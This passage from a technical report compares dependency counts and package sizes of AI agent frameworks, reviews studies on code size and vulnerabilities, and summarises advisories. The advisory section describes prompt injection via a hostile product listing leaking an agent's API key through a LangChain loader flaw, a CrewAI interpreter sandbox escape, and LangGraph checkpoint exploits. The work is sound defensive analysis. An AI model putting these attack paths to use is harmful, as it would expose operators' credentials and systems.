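Taken literally, the statement is wrong, because CrewAI had 30 direct dependencies in April 2026, and the later crewai-core package alone has 12. The PyPI page includes instructions for Windows users who cannot build chroma-hnswlib, a component of the chromadb database. It also describes the anonymous usage data that CrewAI collects, which requires the OpenTelemetry packages. Users can turn off this collection with an environment variable, but the packages remain installed.

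Two answers later, the page states that CrewAI has "no dependencies on LangChain or other agent frameworks", which suggests a narrower meaning for the earlier statement. That meaning is consistent with the 2026 requirements, which include databases, file readers and client libraries but no general agent framework. Even the narrower claim would have been false for version 0.30.11, which required LangChain.

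CrewAI's independence from other agent frameworks helps defenders somewhat, because a flaw in LangChain no longer automatically affects CrewAI users. But independence is a poor guide to how many third-party packages run in the same environment as the agent's credentials. The two dependency lists also don't support the claim that CrewAI is leaner than LangChain, though it may be faster.

### File sizes as a rough substitute for line counts

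The size of a published package gives some idea of how much code its developers wrote. The langchain 1.4.7 wheel is 170.5 kB, according to LangChain, and the crewai 1.15.37 wheel is 1.4 MB, about eight times as large. Compression and any bundled data affect these sizes, so crewai does not necessarily have eight times as many lines of code.

The two wheels also cover different shares of their frameworks. LangChain's wheel leaves out langchain-core and langgraph, which contain much of the code that any LangChain agent runs. CrewAI's wheel leaves out crewai-core, but that package contains only shared utilities. A fair comparison would add up the wheel sizes of all the packages in each default install that the project's own developers maintain.

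Files for a single release vary in size almost as much. The source archive of crewai 1.15.37 is 8.4 MB, six times the size of the wheel. For langchain 1.4.7, the source archive is 762.8 kB, more than four times the size of the wheel. Arch Linux lists langchain 1.3.14 at 254.9 KB as a compressed package and 1.7 MB once installed. The installed figure probably includes compiled copies of the Python files, which Arch's packages usually contain.

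Sizes are more useful for comparing versions of the same project. The langchain 1.2.10 wheel in IBM's index is 109 KB, so the main package grew by more than half between February and the release of version 1.4.7 in the autumn. Its list of direct dependencies had not changed as of July. The size of LangChain's own code and the number of packages it requires evidently vary independently.

A line count of the LangChain repository would include a lot of code that `pip install langchain` does not install. The repository holds the main package, langchain-core, langchain-classic, numerous integration packages, text-splitting tools and a standard test suite, according to Factory's *LangChain*, a machine-written guide to the code. The count would also miss langgraph and the langsmith client, which every installation includes but whose code is kept elsewhere.

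Factory's guide includes a page of code statistics, but its figures would need checking against the packages themselves. It lists langgraph and langsmith as direct dependencies of langchain-core, but version 1.4.0 requires only langsmith of the two. This error would add langgraph and its companion packages to the dependency count of every program that uses langchain-core alone.

### Differences that survive a change of method

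CrewAI's default install is larger than LangChain's by every available measure. It has 30 direct dependencies, ten times as many as LangChain. Adding the packages that langchain-core and langgraph require brings LangChain's count to at least 15 and reduces the ratio to two to one. The gap would widen again if the packages that CrewAI's direct dependencies require were also counted.

CrewAI also appears larger than LangChain when all packages are counted. FOSSA lists 37 dependencies for langchain-openai, including langchain-core. An application that uses an OpenAI model through LangChain also needs langchain-openai itself, langchain, langgraph and langgraph's three companion packages, for a total of at least 43. Crewai 0.201.1 and its dependencies came to 142 packages, or roughly 86 without chromadb and pyvis. The exact ratio is uncertain because the figures come from different dates and methods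 and LangChain's is a minimum, but only a large error would change which framework has more packages.

CrewAI's default install is larger because it includes databases, document readers and telemetry, most of which LangChain leaves to the developer. A LangChain application that adds a vector database and a PDF reader could be close to CrewAI in size, so the comparison holds for default installs but may not hold for finished applications.

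Smaller differences matter little. CrewAI's change from 26 to 25 direct dependencies around version 1.0 reveals little about the amount of installed code, and a reorganisation like the one in May 2026 can change the reported figures more than the code users install. Ranking all four frameworks would first require deciding whether to measure LlamaIndex's core or its bundle, and which of AutoGen's extras to include.

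The table covers LangChain and CrewAI only and gives direct dependencies without extras.

| Package and version | Date | Direct dependencies | Notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langchain 1.2.10 | February 2026 | 3 | 16 extras, one for each listed integration | IBM |
| langchain 1.3.14 | July 2026 | 3 | Same three packages | Arch Linux |
| langchain-core 1.4.0 | May 2026 | 9 | Includes the LangSmith client | LangChain |
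| langgraph 1.x | Undated | 6 | Two already required by langchain | Mintlify |
| crewai 0.30.11 | 2024 | 12 | Requires LangChain | Moura |
| crewai 0.201.1 | Autumn 2025 | 26 | 141 dependencies in total | CrewAI user forum |
| crewai, about 1.0.0 | Late 2025 | 25 | LiteLLM now an extra | Moura |
| crewai, about 1.10.1 | Early 2026 | 28 | Pyvis removed, lancedb added | Moura |
| crewai 1.14.3 | April 2026 | 30 | Index shows 53 with extras | DepScope |
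| crewai-core 1.14.5 | May 2026 | 12 | Installed with crewai | LaLonde |

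## How much code do optional integrations add?

The crewai-tools package, CrewAI's collection of ready-made tools, adds 22 packages to an installation of crewai. LangChain and AutoGen users have to add an integration to the default install, because neither framework can call a model without one. How much code this adds depends on which integrations they choose and how the framework distributes them.

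### Three ways to ship an integration

An integration usually has two parts. The connector translates between the framework and an outside service. The client library, often written by the service's provider, communicates with the service.

A framework can put the connector in its main package and leave out the client library. Every user then has the connector on disk, but it doesn't run unless the program uses it. LangChain originally worked this way. In a 2023 plan for reorganising the code, LangChain explained that none of the client libraries were required, so the code had to import each one inside the functions and classes that used it. If the library is missing, the import fails and the user has to install it. The framework's developers publish updates to the connector but not to the library.

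An extra lets the user install the client library together with the framework, in a version that the framework's developers have approved. The code that connects the framework to the library is often already on disk. For example, AutoGen's autogen-ext package contains code for running commands in Docker, which isolates programs in containers. According to Microsoft's *Installation* page, that code needs the `docker` extra. Choosing an extra affects only what is installed, so the library still runs only when the program imports it.

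An integration package contains the connector and requires the client library, so neither is on disk until the user installs the package. The program then imports the package by name. The framework's company, the service's provider or a volunteer may control that name on PyPI and can publish updates. Some extras install integration packages. For example, LangChain's current `openai` extra installs langchain-openai.

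With all three methods, code that is not imported normally does not run. However, a package can install a startup file that Python processes every time it starts, so a malicious package can run code without being imported.

### How LangChain moved its integrations out

LangChain has used all three methods. An early version of LangChain's *Installation* page listed a minimal install, an `llms` extra for the common model providers, and an `all` extra that installed the libraries for every integration.

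By December 2023, LangChain's main package contained nearly 700 integrations. According to LangChain (2023), users found it hard to tell which libraries an integration needed, developers could not tell which integrations were well tested, and the integrations changed too quickly for one version number to describe them all. LangChain therefore moved them into a new package, langchain-community, in a commit that added 187,004 lines and deleted 152,317 across 2,616 files. These figures give a rough idea of how much of the framework consisted of integrations, although they are not a count of source code and moved text can appear in both.

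At first the move did not reduce what users installed. In version 0.1, the langchain package still required langchain-community, so that old programs would keep working. LangChain's *Installation* page from that period confirms that installing langchain also installed the connectors, but not the client libraries.

LangChain 0.2.0, released in May 2024, removed the main package's dependency on langchain-community. LangChain's *Overview* of the release gives three reasons: the main package was supposed to work with any provider, langchain-community could not be versioned properly, and depending on it "increases the vulnerability surface of langchain". After the change, the main package still had 11 required dependencies, including the numerical library NumPy and the database library SQLAlchemy. The 1.x series has three.

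LangChain gave the most popular integrations their own packages. In a later installation guide, LangChain tells users to install langchain-openai and similar packages individually, and to add langchain-community only for integrations without their own package.

LangChain is retiring langchain-community. Version 0.4.2, which LangChain (2026) released on 22 May, carries a warning that the package is "being sunset". Some months earlier, chadj2 had counted 147 open pull requests (proposed code changes) and only three commits in December (*Langchain-community maintenance EOL?*). After the announcement, VaibhavBhinge asked what to use instead, and another forum member recommended a dedicated package for each provider (*Recommended migration path for tools and integrations following the langchain-community sunset?*).

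Not every integration has a dedicated package. In *Langchain-community sunset*, Aashishkumar-07 looked for one for FAISS, a similarity-search library, and found none. Other users recommended keeping a private copy of the integration's code and fixing bugs there. A team that does this no longer depends on LangChain for that integration, but it has to find and fix security flaws itself.

The langchain-community package is large because it contains connectors for many services, but version 0.4.2 has only 11 direct dependencies. Users have to install most of the client libraries separately. Mintlify's LangChain guide is therefore misleading when it warns that the package "includes many dependencies".

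### Catalogues of integrations

LlamaIndex made a similar change in one step in February 2024, when version 0.10 moved hundreds of integrations into separate PyPI packages (LlamaIndex, 2024). *Python Tooling at Scale* (Pippi, 2025) reported that the project had more than 650 packages by May 2025. Most were integrations or "packs", which are ready-made application templates.

The project's own description, in *llama-index 0.14.19* (Liu, 2026), gives a lower figure of "over 300" integration packages, as does an older description from LlamaIndex. Pippi's total also includes packs, so the two numbers do not necessarily conflict, but the advertised one is evidently out of date.

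Neither number measures what a user installs. Version 0.14.19 of the llama-index starter bundle has five direct dependencies: the core, a command-line tool, the language-processing library NLTK, and two integrations for OpenAI's models. LlamaIndex's *Installation and Setup* guide also lists a file-reading package in the bundle, but this version does not require it directly. A user of the bundle therefore starts with two or three integrations out of several hundred. The catalogue also includes packages whose developers no longer fix bugs in them, such as *llama-index-packs-longrag*, which is still on PyPI.

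AutoGen has far fewer integration packages than LlamaIndex because a single package, autogen-ext, contains many integrations, including agents, model clients, tools, code executors and runtimes. Installing `autogen-ext[openai]` also installs the Docker connector, but not the Docker client library. Counting packages would therefore make AutoGen look much smaller than LlamaIndex, even though an AutoGen user may have more unused connectors on disk.

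### What crewai-tools 0.75.0 adds

The dependency tree in *Installation failure of crewai-tools on Python 3.13.7* shows that crewai-tools 0.75.0, a collection of integrations, adds 22 dependencies to crewai and its existing 141, an increase of about 15%. Without extras, crewai-tools has 11 direct dependencies. One is crewai, and two others, requests and tiktoken, are already among crewai's dependencies. The remaining eight are new and bring in 14 more packages that crewai doesn't already depend on.

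| Addition | New packages | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Stagehand | 7 | Control of a web browser |
| LanceDB | 6 | A second vector database |
| YouTube libraries | 3 | Videos and transcripts |
| Beautiful Soup | 2 | Text extraction from web pages |
| python-docx | 2 | Reading and writing Word files |
| Docker client | 1 | Control of containers |
| pypdf | 1 | Reading and editing PDF files |

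The Docker client lets an agent's tools start containers and run code in them. On an ordinary Linux installation, a program that can send commands to Docker's background service can usually take over the whole machine. Stagehand uses Playwright, a browser automation library, to let an agent click buttons, fill in forms and act on websites where the browser is logged in. Playwright normally downloads the browser with a separate command, so the package count does not include the browser.

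LanceDB adds code but little new capability, because crewai already installs chromadb, another vector database. Pypdf overlaps with crewai's PDF reader, and Stagehand's client for Anthropic's models connects the agent to a provider that LiteLLM already supported. The YouTube, web page and Word libraries add some capability because they let an agent read more kinds of material, but this also gives attackers more places to hide instructions.

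The number of packages an integration adds is a poor guide to what it lets the agent do. The Docker client is a single package, while LanceDB needs six and lets the agent do little that is new. The model also can't use an installed library until the developer attaches a tool that uses it.

The Docker client adds little to what malicious code inside the process can do. If the agent's user account is allowed to control Docker, any package in the process can send the same commands without the client. Removing the client without revoking that permission therefore barely limits an attacker, though it does take a tool away from the model.

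Crewai-tools is a separate package, but a developer who installs it only for the Word reader also gets the browser library and the Docker client. This version of Stagehand also requires LiteLLM, so its users would still have needed LiteLLM after CrewAI later made it optional.

Some tools in the collection need packages beyond the 22 it installs by default. In its July 2025 release notes, CrewAI (2025) mentions a crewai-tools function that searches a MongoDB database, but the tree contains no MongoDB client. Evidently, the connector is built in but users have to add the library.

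### Does splitting a framework reduce the code to trust?

LangChain argued for dropping langchain-community because a smaller main package contains less code that could be vulnerable. This is right for people who use none of the moved integrations. Hundreds of connectors are no longer installed on their machines, so their programs cannot load them by accident, and a malicious release of langchain-community would no longer reach every LangChain user.

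A user who needs an integration gains much less from splitting. The connector and its client library run in the agent's process, with access to its credentials, whichever package they came from. Splitting removes the other connectors if the one the user needs has its own package. A team that needs the FAISS connector still has to install langchain-community, with all its remaining integrations. Version 0.4.2 of that package also requires langchain-classic, which contains LangChain's older functions, so the team's trusted computing base (TCB) may not have shrunk at all.

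Splitting integrations into separate packages can also add publishers. In August 2025, Oracle's *Install LangChain OCI Package for Generative AI Integration* (2025) announced that the connector for Oracle's cloud had moved from langchain-community to a new package, langchain-oci, and that only the new package would get bug fixes. Langchain-oci is not among the 120 projects on LangChain's PyPI account, so its users have to trust another publisher. This requires less new trust than installing a copy of the FAISS connector from an unknown publisher would, because these users already relied on Oracle for the client library and the cloud service.

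Users can install more packages without relying on more publishers. Under an older LlamaIndex contributor guide, volunteers submit their integrations to the project's repository, and the LlamaIndex team publishes them. A user who installs ten integrations this way gets code from perhaps ten groups of authors but needs to trust only one publisher. But an attacker who took over the team's publishing system could alter all ten.

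Separate packages make updates easier to control. A defender can pin one connector while updating the rest, and each package specifies which client library versions it accepts. But there are more updates to review. LlamaIndex's changelog for 19 August 2026 covers the core and 40 other packages. The entries for five Couchbase packages include "Add telemetry", so updating them could add new data collection to an application even if the core stays the same.

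Developers can also split packages by risk. LangChain put some tools that run Python code or write and execute database queries into langchain-experimental, partly because its developers thought the tools might introduce vulnerabilities. Users who don't need these tools can leave out the package, which probably improves security more than removing the same number of lines of harmless connectors.

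### Integrations in a separate process

All the integrations described so far run inside the agent's process. The alternative is a tool server, a separate program that carries out actions at the agent's request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for communicating with tool servers. The server sends the framework a list of its tools, and the framework passes their descriptions to the model. When the model requests a tool, the framework sends the server the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs its own code and returns the result.

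In the shop example, the inventory tool runs in the agent's process, so any package in that process can read the database password. If the developer moves the tool to a server, only the server needs the password. Malicious code in the agent's process could still use the tool to check how many headphones are in stock, but it could not read the customer table unless the server had a tool for that. A compromised database library on the server could not directly read the agent's key for the model provider.

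This protection depends on how the developer runs the server. If the framework starts it on the same machine under the same user account, the server can open the same files and may inherit the agent's environment variables, including its API keys. Running the server under a separate account or in a container, with its own credentials, isolates it much better. Even then, a compromised server can misuse its own credentials or return text that misleads the model. The model can also request a harmful action that the server allows, so the server has to check each request.

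A separate server does not reduce the total amount of code, and the agent needs some extra code to communicate with it. The `mcp` extra increases the crewai-tools tree from 22 packages to 28. The added packages include Starlette, a toolkit for building web servers, because the MCP library contains both server and client code. Connecting the agent to more servers adds no packages to its own process, although each server can give the model new capabilities.

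## Do larger codebases and longer dependency lists have more vulnerabilities?

Larger programs tend to have more known vulnerabilities, but the relationship is too weak to show which of two programs is safer. Most of the evidence comes from studies of operating systems, browsers and Java projects that predate agent frameworks.

### Windows Vista, Firefox and Linux

*Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) examined Windows Vista, which had more than 40 million lines of code. It compared the number of vulnerabilities in each of Vista's compiled files, called binaries, with the binary's size, complexity, dependencies and editing history. A binary counted as vulnerable if Microsoft had changed it in a security update after release.

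The team used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the binaries in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Lines of code had a correlation of 0.281 with vulnerabilities, and the number of edits had the highest correlation, 0.292. Both are small by the convention the team followed, in which a correlation above 0.1 is small and one above 0.3 is medium. The number of direct dependencies on other binaries had a correlation of 0.168, and the number of indirect dependencies had no significant correlation.

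The team also tried to predict which binaries were vulnerable. A model that combined all these measures typically found only about one in five of the vulnerable binaries. Another model, which used only the names of the binaries that each one depended on, found two in five, and about 60% of its warnings were correct. For Vista, then, knowing which dependencies a binary had was more useful than knowing how many it had. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that dependencies indicate what a program does. For example, programs that connect to the internet share certain dependencies and are more likely to have vulnerabilities.

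Vista is one product from one company, and its binaries depended on other parts of Windows, not on packages from outside publishers. *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) examined individual files in two open-source projects: the Firefox browser, with over two million lines, and a version of the Linux kernel, with over three million. Fewer than 1.4% of the files had a known vulnerability. Those files were typically longer than the others, and the difference was statistically significant in both projects.

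Some of the team's models used only measures of complexity, including lines of code. In Firefox, these models flagged 22% to 34% of the files and caught 76% to 86% of the vulnerable ones. But they mostly picked out big files, and the flagged files contained 74% to 85% of all the code. Compared with choosing files at random, an inspector using the models would have read at most 7% less code, and in the worst case 3% more. The flagged files therefore had about as many known vulnerabilities per line as Firefox as a whole.

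Models based on how often the code had changed, or on who had worked on it, reduced the amount of code to read by 16% to 42%. But for every model, fewer than 5% of the flagged files had a known vulnerability, though some of the other flagged files may have had undiscovered ones.

### Total vulnerabilities and vulnerabilities per thousand lines

The Firefox result shows why it matters whether a study reports the total number of vulnerabilities in a program or their density, which is the number per thousand lines of code.

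Suppose a small framework has 20,000 lines of code and 10 vulnerabilities, while a large one has 200,000 lines and 40 vulnerabilities. The large framework has four times as many vulnerabilities but less than half the density, with 0.2 per thousand lines compared with 0.5 for the small one.

Density is the better measure of how well developers write and check their code. A defender who runs the whole framework in one process also needs to consider the total, because an attacker may need only one of the 40 flaws. If the large framework adds a library with 50,000 lines and 5 vulnerabilities, its density improves from 0.2 to 0.18 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, even though its total rises from 40 to 45.

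Removing code can also increase the total number of vulnerabilities. Suppose the developers of the small framework replace a mature 10,000-line library that has one vulnerability with 4,000 new lines of their own. If the new code has the framework's usual density of 0.5 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, it will contain about two. The framework then has 6,000 fewer lines, one fewer dependency and one more vulnerability. CrewAI's developers took a similar risk when they dropped LangChain and had to replace some of its functions. Line and dependency counts can't show whether that change increased or reduced the number of vulnerabilities.

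### Vulnerabilities inherited from dependencies

Gkortzis, Feitosa and Spinellis (2021), in *Software reuse cuts both ways*, compared developers' own code with reused code in 1,244 open-source Java projects. They counted known vulnerabilities from public databases and potential ones found by static analysis, which checks code for suspicious patterns without running it. They found that 65% of the projects had at least one vulnerability from a dependency. Projects with more dependencies had more vulnerabilities, and the correlation was strong for both known and potential ones. Larger projects had more potential vulnerabilities in both their own code and reused code.

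The developers' own code seemed more vulnerable than the code they reused, although most projects contained more reused code. Gkortzis and colleagues also cite a study of an Ericsson telecom system by Mohagheghi and colleagues, which found fewer defects per line in reused components than in the rest of the system. Gkortzis and colleagues conclude that reuse neither eliminates vulnerabilities nor introduces an excessive number of them.

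The strong correlation with the number of dependencies arises partly because a project inherits the vulnerabilities of all its dependencies. The Vista study found only a slight relationship, but it counted only the flaws in each binary's own code. A long dependency list is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a framework's own code, even though it adds vulnerabilities to the project as a whole.

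The same arithmetic applies to agent frameworks. Suppose each installed package has a 1% chance of a new vulnerability report each month, independently of the others. LangChain with an OpenAI model needs at least 43 packages, which would have a 35% chance of at least one report in a given month. For the 142 packages of crewai 0.201.1, the chance would be 76%. The 1% is invented, and real packages differ too much for a single figure to describe them.

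### Where flaws arise in language-model software

Three studies from 2025 cover software built around language models. In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed 529 vulnerabilities reported since late 2022 in 77 open-source projects. They are a different team from the one that studied agent developers.

Agent frameworks had 41 of these vulnerabilities in 12 projects, or 3.4 per project, about half the average of 6.9 for all 77 projects. Applications and user interfaces had 210 vulnerabilities in 21 projects, or 10 per project, and tools for logging and operating models had 11.3 per project. Wang and colleagues attribute the high numbers for applications mainly to their exposure to user input, which fits the Vista finding that a program's function matters.

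Most of the flaws (81.5%) were types common in ordinary software, such as path traversal, in which an attacker supplies a file name that leads outside the permitted folder. The other 98 were specific to language models. In 24 of those, the software used the model's output without checking it properly, for instance by running code the model had written.

The average of 3.4 probably overstates how vulnerable agent frameworks are. The team started with 567 repositories, but the vulnerabilities came from only 77 of them, so the average seems to leave out frameworks with no reported flaws. Some categories are also very small. Frameworks for retrieving documents, which are close relatives of agent frameworks, averaged 10.5 vulnerabilities per project, but that figure comes from only two projects. The team did not compare project sizes, so the study can't show whether size explains any of these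 differences.

### How far a flaw spreads

A flaw in one package can affect every package that depends on it. In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) mapped 13,486 packages related to language models from PyPI and npm, the main JavaScript registry, and traced 180 known vulnerabilities from the flawed packages to their direct and indirect dependents.

| Steps from the flawed package | Mean packages affected | Median | Maximum |
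|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 3 | 59 |
| 2 | 142.1 | 5 | 1,043 |
| 3 | 237.8 | 31 | 580 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few packages have very many dependents. One flaw in transformers, a popular library for running and training models, potentially affected 1,336 other packages. A more typical flaw affected five packages at the second step.

For someone choosing a framework, whether it relies on one of these hubs may therefore matter more than whether it has 40 or 50 dependencies. A short list offers little protection if it includes a hub. OpenAI's client had 1,891 direct dependents, more than any other package on the map, and both langchain-openai and crewai 0.201.1 install it.

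The map covers only part of a normal installation, because Hu and colleagues excluded general-purpose packages. About 85% of the packages on the map had at most one dependency, far fewer than crewai has. The data end in February 2025, before the release of LangChain 1.0.

### How long fixes take

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers 52 repositories of open-source language models and 890 known vulnerabilities in the packages those repositories used. It does not cover repositories for agent frameworks.

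Half of the vulnerabilities had existed for more than 56 months before disclosure. An earlier study of Python packages in general found a median of 39 months. The packages' developers released fixes for 68.9% of the vulnerabilities before disclosure and for another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days for the later fixes. The remaining 3.1% had no fix.

Users are protected only once they install the fixed version. When the maintainers of model repositories updated a vulnerable dependency, they took a median of 11 days from the fixed version's release, and the slowest update took 502 days. The median understates the delay because it leaves out maintainers who never updated. Only nine of the 52 repositories had accepted any change related to a vulnerability.

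Of the 33 repositories that listed their requirements, 25 allowed at least one vulnerable version of a package. Liu and colleagues found that 19.8% of pins, which allow only one exact version, specified a vulnerable one. Among looser requirements, 28.5% included a vulnerable version in the permitted range. The second figure overstates the risk for new installations because installers usually choose the newest version allowed, whereas a pin to a vulnerable version installs that version every time.

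Many operators are also slow to update. Wang and colleagues found 63,243 language-model services that responded over the public internet, and 45.6% appeared to be running a version with a known, remotely exploitable vulnerability. Three popular applications (Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify) accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerable services, so this result is weak evidence about agent frameworks.

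### Reported flaws and the attention a project gets

All of these studies count reported flaws, and people search some projects much harder than others. Of the 529 vulnerabilities in Wang and colleagues' study, 348 came from huntr, a platform that rewards people for finding flaws in AI software. Huntr also supplied 148 of the 180 in Hu and colleagues' study, though that share is somewhat inflated because the team kept the huntr record whenever several sources listed the same flaw. The two studies also share three authors, so they are not fully independent evidence.

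A popular framework attracts more researchers and may get more vulnerability reports even if its code is no worse. Large frameworks are often popular, which could make size look more dangerous than it is. Wang and colleagues considered only projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, so their data exclude obscure ones. A small framework with no reported vulnerabilities may be safe, or researchers may not have examined it.

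Vulnerability reports can be very uneven. The machine-learning library TensorFlow accounted for 200 of the 239 vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues recorded for 2021, and one release fixed 117 low-severity flaws. A concentrated search for flaws seems a more likely explanation than unusually bad programming that year. Together with the web framework Django and the automation tool Ansible, TensorFlow accounted for 71% of all 890 vulnerabilities in the study. Using one of these three packages therefore raises a project's count far more than adding a few ordinary dependencies would.

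Liu and colleagues' data give only limited support to the idea that popularity raises vulnerability counts. Packages used by the most repositories averaged about 32 vulnerabilities, compared with about 12 for those used by the fewest. But the rank correlation between use and vulnerabilities was only 0.147 and not statistically significant, so a few packages with very high counts may explain the gap.

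Packages whose vulnerabilities had been fixed were more popular, with a median of 63,144 stars, against 13,079 for those with unfixed vulnerabilities. A defender who chooses an obscure package to avoid a long list of reported flaws could therefore end up with flaws that nobody fixes.

### What a scanner's alert means

A dependency scanner compares the names and versions of installed packages with a database of known vulnerabilities. An alert means that a vulnerable version is present, but not necessarily that an attacker can trigger the flaw. Liu and colleagues did not test whether attackers could trigger the vulnerabilities they counted. Hu and colleagues point out that a vulnerable dependency puts a program at risk only if the program calls the vulnerable code.

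A flaw in how the interactive shell IPython handles typed commands would produce an alert on every server with crewai 0.201.1, even though an agent that answers customers never opens the shell. Reachability analysis, which checks whether a program can call the flawed code, can help rule out such alerts.

Because of alerts like this one, a long dependency list can increase the number of alerts much more than it increases the attack surface. IPython would still be part of the trusted computing base (TCB). A clean scan does not rule out vulnerabilities, because scanners can miss libraries bundled inside packages.

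### Size among agent frameworks

None of the studies cited here isolates the effect of size among agent frameworks. Most cover other kinds of software, and the Firefox and Linux study covers C and C++ code, which is prone to memory errors that Python mostly prevents.

To isolate the effect of size, a study would have to measure the lines of code and dependencies of exact versions, and count the vulnerabilities reported over the same period. It would also have to control for each framework's popularity, age and features. For example, a framework that runs model-written code gives attackers opportunities that a larger framework without this feature may not.

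The small number of frameworks is another obstacle. With 12, as in Wang and colleagues' study, a correlation between size and vulnerabilities would have to be nearly 0.6 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That is about twice the correlation for lines of code in Vista, so a study that small would probably miss a correlation as weak as Vista's. Researchers could get more data by comparing successive versions of the same framework, such as CrewAI before and after it removed its diagram library. Popularity would also differ less between neighbouring versions than between CrewAI and LangChain.

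## Where in the frameworks have serious vulnerabilities been found?

Most of the serious flaws in agent frameworks have been in code that rebuilds saved objects, queries databases, fetches web addresses or runs programs. Of eight selected advisories from 2025 and 2026, four concern packages in LangChain's default install and four concern optional integrations for LangGraph, LlamaIndex and CrewAI. None concerns a third-party dependency, but this is weak evidence that dependencies are safe.

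An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw, the affected versions and usually the fix. Most of these flaws have a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared international catalogue.

### The loader in langchain-core

Programs often save an object, such as a chat message, as plain data and rebuild it later, which is called deserialization. Deserialization is risky because the data determines which objects the program creates, and creating an object can run code.

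LangChain marks its saved objects with a reserved key. Until December 2025, the saving functions in langchain-core did not escape ordinary data that contained the same key, so the loading functions treated that data as a LangChain object. GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory for this flaw (CVE-2025-68664), lists 12 ways applications could be vulnerable.

An attacker could exploit the loader without supplying a saved file. Prompt injection can influence extra fields in a model's reply, and some of LangChain's older streaming functions saved and reloaded those fields internally. By default, when the loader processed one kind of saved object, it read a secret from the environment variable named in that object. The shop's agent keeps its OpenAI key in an environment variable, so if the shop had used one of those functions, a hostile product listing alone might have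 exposed the key.

Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata (2025) found the flaw and worked out how an attacker could steal a secret even without seeing the model's replies. The loader could create only classes on an allowlist, and most of them do nothing harmful when created. But one class, in the integration package for Amazon's models, sends a web request as soon as it is created. The attacker could choose the request's address and include the secret in it.

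LangChain's default install does not include that integration package, so an application that had it installed for some other purpose was at greater risk, even though the flaw was in langchain-core. The loader imports whatever class is named in the saved data, so an attacker could activate installed code that the application never used.

LangChain fixed the escaping in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81. It also narrowed the allowlist, stopped the loader from reading environment variables by default, and blocked a template format that can run Python code.

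These new defaults did not protect some older functions, which explicitly set the loader to accept every class on LangChain's full list. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) describes this second flaw, CVE-2026-44843. To exploit it, an attacker needed an application that accepted structured data from users, passed it to LangChain without checking, and used one of the older functions. The attacker could then plant false messages in the saved conversation and possibly obtain credentials.

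LangChain fixed the second flaw in versions 1.3.3 and 0.3.85 and began retiring the functions. The same update blocked a way to bypass the December fix. Thirty stable versions of langchain-core, from 1.2.5 to 1.3.2, had the December fix but not the one from May.

GitHub rated the December flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), assuming that the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. NIST assumed that it cannot, so its score in NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) is lower, at 8.2 (high). GitHub's assumption seems more realistic for an agent, because a stolen key gives access to another company's service.

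### LangGraph's saved checkpoints

LangGraph can save an agent's state as a checkpoint after each step so that the agent can resume later. Loading a checkpoint also involves deserialization.

Docker's *CVE-2025-64439* describes a flaw in LangGraph's default component for saving and loading checkpoints. The component had an unsafe mode in which loading a malicious checkpoint could run any Python code. It normally used the msgpack format instead, but switched to the unsafe mode if the text contained certain invalid Unicode values, so an attacker who could get such values into the agent's state could trigger the switch. Version 3.0 of the langgraph-checkpoint package no longer rebuilds custom objects saved in that mode.

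Public records differ on which package had this flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes it to an optional package that stores checkpoints in SQLite, a small database. GitHub's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025), names langgraph-checkpoint, which every LangGraph installation includes. GitHub is more likely to be right, because all checkpointing used the faulty component by default. Someone who relied on INCIBE's entry would probably be wrong to count this as a flaw in an integration.

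Attackers could combine two other LangGraph flaws to run code, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*. The SQLite package had an SQL injection flaw (CVE-2025-67644), which let input become part of a database command. An attacker who could influence a search of the agent's history could use this flaw to manipulate checkpoints. The main langgraph package had a flaw in how it loaded data in msgpack, the safer format in the earlier case (CVE-2026-28277), so a manipulated checkpoint could run code.

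*When Your AI Agent's Memory Becomes a Security Liability*, a summary by the security company Check Point reposted by stsurajthapa (2026), lists model keys, customer data and conversation history among the things a compromised LangGraph server exposes. Users without the SQLite package avoided its SQL injection flaw but still had the msgpack flaw, which was a risk if an attacker could alter their checkpoints in some other way.

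### Database connectors in LlamaIndex

LlamaIndex's most serious flaw in this selection, CVE-2025-1793, was SQL injection in several vector database connectors. Wiz's *CVE-2025-1793* lists eight affected connectors, including those for ClickHouse, Couchbase and Oracle. According to OSV's *GHSA-v3c8-3pr6-gr7p* (2025), an attacker could read and write data, possibly including other users' data, depending on how the application used LlamaIndex.

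The starter bundle includes none of these eight connectors, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1793* (2025) lists the affected software only as LlamaIndex, from version 0.12.21 up to but not including 0.12.28. The connectors are separate packages, so the main package's version does not show which ones a user has. A scanner that relied on this range would warn people who had installed none of the connectors, and it could miss someone who had updated the main package but kept an old connector.

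### CrewAI's code interpreter and web tools

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and software makers disclose flaws, published four CrewAI vulnerabilities in March 2026. Two involved the code interpreter, a tool that let an agent run Python code in a Docker container. According to CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), the tool switched to a restricted Python mode if it could not reach Docker. This mode blocked a list of dangerous modules but omitted ctypes, so code could escape the restrictions by using ctypes to call C functions directly (CVE-2026-2275).

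An attacker could exploit this through prompt injection, but only if the developer had enabled code execution or added the tool. CrewAI pointed out that its documentation described the switch, but conceded that users might expect Docker to isolate the code at all times. The company first planned a very small change, adding ctypes to the list of blocked modules. By 20 May it had removed the whole tool and was advising developers to use external sandboxes.

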